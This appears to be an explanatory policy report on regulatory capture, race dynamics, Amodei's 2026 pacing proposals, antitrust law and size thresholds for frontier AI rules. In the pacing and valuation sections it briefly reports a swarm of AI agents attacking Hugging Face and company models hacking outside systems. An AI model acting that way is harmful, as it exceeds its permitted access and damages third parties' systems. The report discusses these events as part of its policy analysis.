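### What experts mean by capture, and who lobbies for what

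Regulatory capture requires more than dependence on companies. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. This definition excludes bad rules that officials wrote by themselves and good rules that companies asked for.

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The participants, mostly American, included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people from think tanks and campaign groups. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways companies influence policy, invited additions, and asked which mattered most.

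| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it as important |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture: funding research or supplying its computers | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting facts | 9 |
| Status: officials' deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
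| Media capture | 7 |

Several of these channels work without any action by a company, as long as officials depend on it. One participant, a former congressional staffer, compared arguing with companies over technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics. The company knows more and can always produce more numbers.

Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured. Most also feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all, whereas the usual complaint is that incumbents seek strict rules to keep rivals out. Only three interviews covered the use of AI policy against competitors. One economist thought that regulatory barriers were irrelevant compared with "billion-dollar training runs". The interviews are evidence against the claim that safety rules are mainly a plot by incumbents, but they do not settle whether such rules entrench incumbents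 unintentionally.

The sample was small and not random, and the list of channels may have prompted some answers. The counts measure how many experts mentioned a channel, not how well it works. No general-purpose AI rules were in force in the United States, Britain or the EU at the time, so the experts interviewed could not describe how companies influence enforcement.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further in the companies' defence, arguing that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. A central AI regulator would also attract pressure from professions that AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and doctors. Weakening the AI companies would not remove that pressure, and might make it more effective.

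Spending on lobbying has grown since the interviews. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry employed 85 per cent of them. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on lobbying in 2025, which for Anthropic was several times its 2024 spending. Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying across all subjects. Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 and opposes strict state rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more AI regulation.

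The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why a few large companies can lobby more easily than many small ones. Suppose a weaker rule would save an industry $90 million and a successful campaign for it costs $10 million. With three equal companies, each would save $30 million, so any one would gain by paying for the whole campaign. With fifteen, each would save $6 million, so none would pay for it alone. But a few companies have this advantage only if they want the same thing. The opposing donations by people at OpenAI and by Anthropic suggest that they disagree on some questions, and this disagreement protects the public more than the number of companies does.

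Challengers also lobby. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. A government that wants a national champion may weaken a rule for an entrant as readily as for an incumbent. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), from AIAL, a research group in Dublin, draws on campaigns against tobacco, drug and oil companies and calls for binding rules on all contact between governments and industry, which would cover entrants and incumbents.

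### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation shows how a strong regulator can come to rely on the company it supervises. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf, because it cannot employ enough specialists. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed the employees who did this work at the company. The FAA eventually delegated most of the certification plans for the 737 MAX to them.

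The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not learn how much it had changed before they certified the aircraft in 2017. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Congressional investigators concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. They also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the employees who did the FAA's work reported feeling undue pressure.

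Dependence on Boeing's information and staff weakened the FAA even though it had full legal powers, decades of experience and agreed technical standards. AI regulators have less of all three. The promise of company staff to work beside government evaluators therefore calls for caution, although Anthropic's staff would assist the government's testers, whereas Boeing's employees made findings in the government's place.

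The crashes are weak evidence that having few manufacturers was to blame. The FAA also delegates work to much smaller companies, and it would have lacked specialists even if there had been ten large manufacturers. Competition contributed to the problem, because Boeing was hurrying to match a new Airbus plane and wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators.

A two-company market did not prevent a long suspension either. The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019, after China and Europe had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months. Fewer than 400 were in service, out of more than 20,000 airliners worldwide, and Boeing's other aircraft kept flying. As with Fable 5, the regulator suspended a new product and left the supplier in business. When a panel blew out of another MAX in January 2024, the FAA limited Boeing's production to 38 MAX aircraft a month, which slowed the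 company's growth without taking working aircraft from airlines.

### Arthur Andersen and KPMG

Auditing is closer to the supplier example. In 2002 five firms audited almost all large American companies. Prosecutors charged one of them, Arthur Andersen, with obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron, and a jury convicted it that June. Clients had already begun to leave, and Andersen gave up auditing public companies within months. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in May 2005, but the firm did not recover.

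Three months after that ruling, KPMG, another of the firms, admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade taxes through sham investments. Prosecutors filed a criminal charge but agreed to drop it if KPMG paid $456 million, accepted an outside monitor and behaved well. The attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, explained that convicting an organisation could harm innocent workers and even the national economy.

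If the four firms had been equal in size, losing KPMG would have left each of the others with a third more work. A large company would have had even less choice, because an auditor may not also sell its client certain consulting services. The settlement is therefore good evidence that authorities weigh the loss of a supplier when they choose a penalty. But KPMG might have avoided trial even in a market of fifteen firms, because it had cooperated and Andersen's collapse had taught prosecutors that a charge alone can destroy an audit firm. Prosecutors also charged some of KPMG's former partners individually.

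In 2006, Japan's regulator suspended ChuoAoyama, the local affiliate of PricewaterhouseCoopers and one of the country's four largest audit firms, from most of its auditing for two months. Some of the firm's accountants had helped a client falsify its books. Many clients left for good, and the firm dissolved the following year. A regulator can suspend one of four suppliers, but even a short suspension may end up closing the firm.

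Frontier AI companies did not have quite this protection in late 2026. The law requires public companies to have an auditor, but nobody has to use a frontier model, and many customers could switch to a competitor or an open-weight model in days. The companies' position would change if hospitals, banks and government offices built essential work around one supplier's model and could not move it quickly. Regulators would then probably treat that supplier more the way prosecutors treated KPMG than the way the Commerce Department treated Anthropic.

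## The case that fewer developers are safer

Having more developers at the frontier would make each one easier to suspend, but it would also make it more likely that one of them causes a disaster. Competition may push companies to take less care, and somebody has to secure and watch every extra company.

### A race in which caution costs the lead

The best-known model of an AI race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses how careful to be. The model uses these variables:

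- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- s is a team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 to 1, which measures how much a team minds losing to another.

The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e.

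Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n. No team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the cost, which gives

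s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if that number is 1 or more. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

A team in a race of ten gains as much from a little extra speed as a team in a race of two. But it expects to win only one time in ten, so it has less reason to worry about what happens if it wins carelessly.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with μ = 2 and e = 1.

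| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five. Only weak teams cut corners when there are two or five teams, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. With ten teams the chance rises to 3.8 per cent, because even fairly strong teams cut corners.

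Frontier companies can test one another's public models, so they are closest to the case in which everyone knows everything. In that case, the leader's safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The average lead is μ/(n + 1), so it shrinks as teams join. A leader whose lead is at least e takes every precaution. Because a leader that nobody can catch has no reason to hurry, this result supports entrenchment as well as having few developers.

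### What the result depends on

The model treats AI development as a single race with one winner. In the market of 2026 the leaders kept overtaking one another, and a company in second place could still earn billions. If coming second is nearly as good as winning, enmity is low. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the danger depends only on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so ten teams with an enmity of 0.5 are as dangerous as five with an enmity of 1. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge and reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims.

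Another assumption of the model is that caution always slows a team down and never wins it a customer, but learning from human feedback made AI systems both better behaved and easier to sell. Nobody in the model can catch a careless team before its AI is finished, so extra teams add no scrutiny.

Other assumptions make the race look safer than it might be. The model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a real company could cause one while behind its competitors. It also assumes that no outcome is worse for a team than causing a disaster, whereas a real company might hope to escape some of the harm.

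Nobody has measured μ or e for AI companies, so the percentages can't be used as forecasts. The incentive behind them is plausible whatever the true values are, and Amodei describes his own industry in much the same way.

### Companies with more to lose

Even without a race, a company with secure profits may be more careful because it has more to lose. The economist Michael Keeley made this argument about American banks in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990). A bank's charter had been valuable partly because regulation limited competition. When competition increased, charters lost value, and Keeley found that banks responded by taking more risk and holding less capital. Banks with more market power held more capital. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought them safer.

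Suppose a gamble gains a company 10 but has a 5 per cent chance of destroying it. A company worth 100 expects to lose 5 and takes the gamble. A company worth 500 expects to lose 25 and refuses. In general, a company accepts if

g > p × V

where g is the gain, p is the chance of ruin and V is the company's value. A rule that keeps rivals out raises V. If Keeley's argument carries over to AI, the entrenchment that a costly rule causes may itself make the leaders more careful.

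John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló reached the opposite result in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005). Earlier models had focused on competition for deposits. But a bank with market power also charges more for loans, and borrowers who owe more interest have a reason to choose riskier projects. More of them then default, so concentration can make banks less safe. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo later pointed out that higher interest from the borrowers who do repay also helps offset a bank's losses. In their model, a bank's risk of failure can drop as the first few competitors enter and rise as more follow.

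A rough equivalent in AI would be a few careful companies charging so much that customers turned to cheaper models with weaker safeguards. This is speculative, but it is a reason to look at what customers do as well as at the companies.

A more serious problem is that the sum leaves out harm to everyone else. If a disaster would also cost outsiders H, society should accept the gamble only if

g > p × (V + H)

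Suppose H is 10,000 and the gamble now gains 30. The company worth 500 accepts because it expects to lose only 25, but the total expected loss is 525. If the company were worth 1,000, it would refuse this gamble but still accept one that gained 60. Courts can make a company pay for harm to others, but they cannot collect more than it owns, so a large company can pay for more of the harm than a small one.

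The calculation also depends on a disaster destroying the company. If a company worth 500 has only a one-in-five chance of failing after a disaster, its expected loss is 0.05 × 0.2 × 500 = 5, and it takes the original gamble just as the company worth 100 does. Entrenchment can therefore discourage the gamble by making the company more valuable, but it can also encourage it by helping the company survive its mistakes, because customers cannot leave and governments cannot do without it.

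The leading AI companies already have a lot to lose. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. At $2 trillion, a 1 per cent chance of ruin costs shareholders $20 billion on average. Altman delayed OpenAI's share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions", which fits Keeley's argument. But Basu also cited a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

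One possible explanation is that investors value these companies for what they might earn by staying ahead. If so, delay threatens a company's value, much as an accident does. The banks Keeley studied did not have to outpace rivals to keep their charters, so his evidence applies best to a company whose position is already secure.

### When customers prefer less care

Competition can also reduce safety because customers ask for less of it. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel studied this in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), using about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where private stations decide whether a car is clean enough to stay on the road. Drivers want to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which station drivers choose.

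Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Bennett and colleagues concluded that competition pushed stations towards illegal leniency, and that new stations used leniency to win their first customers.

This is good evidence that competition can weaken safety when lax standards benefit the buyer and harm someone else. Parts of the AI market fit that description. A programmer may prefer a model that refuses fewer requests, even though some refusals protect people whose computers the programmer's code would attack. Evaluators that compete for developers' business may face the same pressure as the testing stations, since a developer can choose the evaluator most likely to pass its model.

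The comparison has limits, because the state restricted what stations could charge, which made leniency one of the few ways to attract customers. AI developers can also compete on price and quality. A hospital buying an AI model may also want strict safeguards, because it could be liable for mistakes. The study is stronger evidence about evaluators than about developers, and it suggests that somebody should check evaluators' work when they compete for customers.

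### Fewer companies to secure and fewer to gamble

A regulator with 100 inspectors can assign 33 to each company if there are three, but only ten to each if there are ten. Having fewer companies also leaves thieves fewer places to steal a model's weights (its trained parameters). If each company has a 5 per cent chance of having its best model stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one such theft is 14 per cent with three companies and 40 per cent with ten.

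In the Forethought note on whether the West should have a single AI project, Hadshar and Davidson accept that a single project would probably be harder to steal from. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money, and access to the government's best protection. But it would also be a more attractive target, so other countries might attack it earlier and with more effort. If there were three companies instead of ten, and the extra attacks raised the chance of theft at each to 15 per cent, the chance of at least one theft would be 39 per cent, almost the same as with ten. A larger project would also have more of some weak points, such as employees and buildings. The government could instead require strong security at several companies, which would have good commercial reasons to comply.

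Hadshar and Davidson also expect that a single Western project would reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams within the project could still race each other, and regulation could limit racing between separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, when companies publish safety research to look responsible or sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

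The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips could lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to slow down at a dangerous moment. But China might pool its own chips in response, and a large government project might be bureaucratic and less inventive. A government that had created the project to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause.

They conclude that centralising is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. They warn readers against being confident that centralising would be good, but call their own conclusion very uncertain. It could be wrong if, for instance, government security turned out to be possible for one project but not for several, or if regulation failed to restrain the race. They think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

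Someone who wants fewer developers can reply that more developers take more gambles, even if none is reckless. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Suppose a new training method is dangerous, and each company has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If the companies make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 27 per cent with three companies and 65 per cent with ten.

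This argument is a strong reply to the hope that competition will make companies responsible, because it applies to responsible companies too. It is weaker for followers that stay a few months behind, because they mostly repeat steps the leaders have taken and learn from the leaders' accidents before running the same risk. A follower adds a new risk when it uses a different method, removes safeguards or reaches the frontier.

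### The pacing proposals of September 2026

The companies at the frontier tried to act on the racing argument in September 2026. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom and make every other risk from AI worse. He was particularly worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. He also thought that within six to twelve months, a more capable version of the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face might use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. He estimated the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

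Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance without adequate checks. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not propose to halt training, but he thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to study the models they already had.

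The plan doesn't require anyone to leave the market, but it would be much easier to carry out with four companies than with twenty. Suppose n equal companies share a profit of 1 each year while they all keep to an agreement. A company that cheats takes the whole profit for one year, after which the agreement collapses and nobody earns anything. Let δ be how much a company values next year's profit compared with this year's. It keeps its word if

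δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

A safety agreement among three companies holds only if each values next year at least 67 per cent as much as this year. With ten companies, the figure is 90 per cent. Economists use the same condition to explain why small groups find it easier to fix prices. Because safety agreements and cartels hold for the same reasons, anything that helps one tends to help the other.

The condition also assumes that cheating brings only a temporary gain. If a company could win the race permanently by cheating once, the others could not punish it afterwards, so they would have to detect the cheating early. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making pacing commitments verifiable.

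Several competitors supported the idea. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reported that Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call, and that Musk and Nadella indicated agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reported that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies had already signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace development.

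President Trump refused, calling the warnings "a hoax" and arguing that the United States had to stay ahead of China. According to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson also feared losing to China and wanted the companies to lead on safety themselves.

David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, told the companies to slow down if they were worried and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He pointed out that their motives were not purely altruistic, since they could face enormous legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Garekar reported that Sacks also saw signs of regulatory capture in a plan that might hobble newer rivals.

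Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone, but if racing is the problem, a company that does so mainly gives up its place in the race. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. The charge of fearing legal claims is also less damaging than it sounds, because liability is supposed to make companies cautious.

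The charge of capture is more convincing. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An agreement that preserves existing commercial advantages also keeps the companies behind the leaders at a disadvantage.

The effect on a smaller company depends on whom the limit covers. Suppose the company is four months behind and the limit stops the leaders from advancing for three months. If the smaller company can keep working, its lag falls to one month. If the limit stops everyone, the smaller company stays four months behind. If everyone must then pass tests based on the leaders' own methods before resuming, the smaller company may fall further behind.

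Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself. Hanley and Rao call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but they also offer a way to structure safety talks until the federal government provides real leadership. They disagree with Amodei mainly about whether companies need an exemption to hold those talks.

### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harms. But they condemn a few kinds, including price fixing and agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. A coordinated pause could look like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be promising one another not to develop or release products.

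Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a company stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other companies stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how the companies commit to the scheme.

| Form of the pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
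| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which triggers the pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The companies sign an agreement with one another | High, because a court might condemn it automatically |
| A law requires the pause | Largely absent, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

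Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In 1978 a professional association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The case for pacing depends on a similar claim, that competition makes a product too dangerous, so companies could not safely rely on that claim in court. Felstead thinks a judge might be more sympathetic when the risk is catastrophic and falls on outsiders. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

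Scripps News reported the lawsuit over the alleged slowdown agreement on 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs would have to prove that the companies made an agreement, because their four chief executives could have publicly endorsed the same idea without one.

Congress could remove much of the risk. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The article pictures the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff. The senators' effort therefore began before Amodei's essay, which counts against the idea that Congress was simply responding to the companies' September campaign.

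In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust specialists' views on whether safety cooperation needs special protection. The most common view was that Congress should not create an antitrust exemption but that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, and the Federal Trade Commission can issue a similar opinion. One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another wanted the government to regulate AI directly, because the major developers had shown that their incentives did not protect the public.

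Guidance is easier to withdraw than a law if companies abuse it, but it protects them less. It would show how the federal agencies view a plan, but customers could still sue. Felstead notes that federal enforcement decisions do not bind state attorneys general either. A law that required safety tests or set a speed limit would avoid most of this difficulty and leave the decision with Congress instead of the companies.

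### What companies and governments have agreed since

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but it did not set a slower pace. Basu describes it as a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules.

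The accord advances Amodei's first step by encouraging other companies to admit evaluators, but it leaves out the limits on progress that were central to his second step. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

International cooperation also advanced slightly. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help both countries respond to an accident, but it does not limit what either builds.

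Limits on pace were still only proposals in late November. Amodei's outline for a federal law included a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its successors, and a broader duty to pace the frontier. He also described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards these principles. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's position that states should mostly be free to go further than a federal law, and that compliance should not shield a company from liability. Both positions make the charge of regulatory capture less convincing, because a company seeking protection from competitors would usually prefer a single predictable national rule and immunity from lawsuits.

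Mowshowitz supports those positions but doubts the strategy behind them. Anthropic competes at the frontier partly so that other companies will copy its safety practices, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low for spreading them to justify speeding up the race.

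All six companies that signed the accord are American. If they slowed down and Chinese developers did not, Moonshot, whose best model was about three months behind in December, could catch up within a few months. Amodei would respond by keeping American controls on chip exports while seeking an agreement with China. He would therefore slow both the leaders and their closest foreign competitors, so government policy would be partly responsible for the small number of frontier developers.

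## Weighing entrenchment and designing rules that cause less of it

A government considering a testing or licensing requirement has to compare the danger the rule removes with the entrenchment it adds. This takes four estimates: how much risk the rule removes, how much it raises the chance of a lasting concentration of power, how bad that concentration would be, and how long the concentration would last after the rule ended. Nobody can measure these well, but writing them down shows where opponents disagree.

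### A break-even example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose AI has a 1.0 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a rule cuts that to 0.8 per cent for five years. The rule removes 0.2 percentage points a year, or about one point in total. (The exact figure is 0.96, because a catastrophe in the first year leaves nothing to prevent in the second.)

Let B be the risk removed, q the number of points the rule adds to the chance of lasting concentration of power, and b how bad that concentration is compared with the catastrophe. The rule is worth having if

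B > q × b

If the two outcomes are equally bad, b is 1, and the rule's benefit and harm are equal if it adds one percentage point to the chance of concentration. Someone who thinks concentration is half as bad as the other outcome would accept an increase of up to two points, and someone who thinks it is twice as bad would accept up to half a point.

Only the increase in risk that a rule causes should count against it. If power has a 20 per cent chance of becoming concentrated without the rule and a 20.6 per cent chance with it, the increase is 0.6 percentage points, and the rule is still worthwhile.

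How long concentrated power lasts matters as much as how bad it is. Suppose the catastrophe would destroy everything of value for 100 years, and each year of concentrated power destroys a share k of that year's value. Concentration that lasts T years is then k × T/100 times as bad as the catastrophe. The table shows how many points the rule can add before it does more harm than good.

| How long the concentration lasts | Each year wholly lost (k = 1) | Half lost (k = 0.5) | A tenth lost (k = 0.1) |
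|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years, ending with the rule | 20 points | 40 points | No limit |
| 20 years, 15 of them after the rule | 5 points | 10 points | 50 points |
| 50 years, 45 of them after the rule | 2 points | 4 points | 20 points |
| 100 years, 95 of them after the rule | 1 point | 2 points | 10 points |

Entrenchment that ends when the rule is repealed can hardly outweigh a real reduction in catastrophic risk. The argument against the rule therefore depends on entrenchment that nobody can reverse after repeal.

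Pettit's objection to unchecked discretion does not fit the formula well, because it concerns a harm that is certain but may be mild. If a rule is certain to keep the leaders in place for two extra years and k is 0.01, the harm is only 0.02 points. If k is 0.1, it is 0.2 points, a fifth of the benefit. A reader who thinks domination is a grave wrong can choose a higher k, but would have to explain why two more years of it are comparable to so large a share of a catastrophe.

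The estimated benefit deserves the same suspicion. If the rule mostly produces paperwork and removes only a tenth as much risk, the break-even point in the original case falls from 1 point to 0.1. Safety rules that reduce risk only slightly but impose high fixed costs are therefore the hardest to defend.

### Counting each harm once

Some harms of entrenchment lead to the same catastrophe the rule is meant to prevent. Weaker independent checks and lost safety inventions do much of their damage by making the release of a dangerous model more likely. If the 0.8 per cent estimate already accounts for this damage, subtracting it again as a harm of entrenchment counts it twice.

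If the estimate leaves out the effects of weaker checks, they belong in the yearly risk, including the years after the rule ends. For example, if weaker checks leave that risk at 1.05 per cent instead of 1.0 per cent for twenty years after repeal, they add about one percentage point to the total risk. That cancels the rule's entire benefit, even without counting the harm from concentrated power.

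Supporters of a rule can make the same mistake. They may expect it to slow racing, or to make companies more careful by giving them more to lose. If those effects help reduce the risk to 0.8 per cent, they are not an additional benefit.

A seizure of power is especially easy to count twice because many people would call it a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues' survey put the global collapse of democracy in the same category as a million deaths. An analyst who took the catastrophe figure from such a survey and then added a separate harm for the loss of democracy would count that loss twice. Analysts can avoid this by sorting harms by outcome, with deaths and destruction under one heading and people's loss of control over whoever governs them, whatever caused it, under another.

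### Size thresholds in California, New York and Europe

Lawmakers have mostly tried to protect entrants by exempting them. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) states the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

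New York has copied this structure in its RAISE Act, which was amended in March and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The EU's AI Act has no revenue test. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, though the developer can argue otherwise.

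| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue test for heavier duties | Over $500 million | $500 million or more | None |
| Developers that pass only the training test | Short transparency report; incident reports within 15 days | Short transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours | Full duties |
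| Models below the training threshold | Exempt | Exempt | The Commission can designate them |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The heavier duties in the two American laws include publishing a safety framework, following it, summarising risk assessments and reporting regularly on the dangers of internal models. A developer below the revenue line has few duties. It must publish a transparency report with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

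These exemptions mainly protect innovation and the trailing companies that users could switch to. They do little to limit the leading companies' discretion.

Lawmakers first added a $100 million revenue threshold to California's AI bill to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The committee's later analysis reports that, in response to opponents' concerns, they raised the threshold to $500 million and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. The higher threshold helped entrants, but dropping the audits spared the largest companies and removed one of the few provisions that would have guaranteed an outside check.

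### What an exemption leaves uncovered

Revenue is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could train one of the world's most capable models and still avoid the heavier American duties. The test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a developer whose revenue jumped from $400 million in 2026 to $4 billion in 2027 would keep its lighter duties until January 2028.

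New York's original test fitted such companies better. The RAISE Act first defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The March amendment replaced this with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. A law could apply the heavier duties to a developer that met either test. This would add little to entrenchment, because a challenger that can raise billions for training can afford a safety team.

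A threshold based on computing power misses developers that need little of it. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which outperformed the original GPT-4, with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, below even the European threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require another law.

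The break-even example can include this gap. Suppose the 1.0 per cent yearly risk comes equally from five capable developers, 0.2 percentage points each, and the rule cuts each developer's share by a fifth. Exempting one of them reduces the rule's benefit over five years from 1.0 points to 0.8. If concentration is as bad as a catastrophe, the exemption is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of lasting concentration by more than 0.2 points.

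The sum changes if dangerous uses move to the exempt developer. If its risk doubled to 0.4 points while that of the other four developers fell to 0.16 each, the yearly total would be 1.04 per cent, slightly higher than with no rule. An exemption is much safer when the small developer's customers are ordinary businesses than when customers choose it mainly because it refuses fewer requests.

Europe's power to designate individual models is a sensible way to address the gap, because officials can apply the rules to one dangerous model without burdening every small developer. But it gives officials discretion, and they have to learn of the model first. The Commission can act on its own initiative or on a warning from its scientific panel.

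### Thresholds that age

A fixed threshold for training compute covers more companies each year. At Korinek and Vipra's figure of 4.1-fold annual growth, the leaders take only about 20 months to go from 10²⁵ operations to 10²⁶. Followers reach the same threshold later, when training at that scale has become cheap. A rule that lawmakers wrote for the leaders then applies to the companies trying to catch them, so it becomes more entrenching even if its text stays the same.

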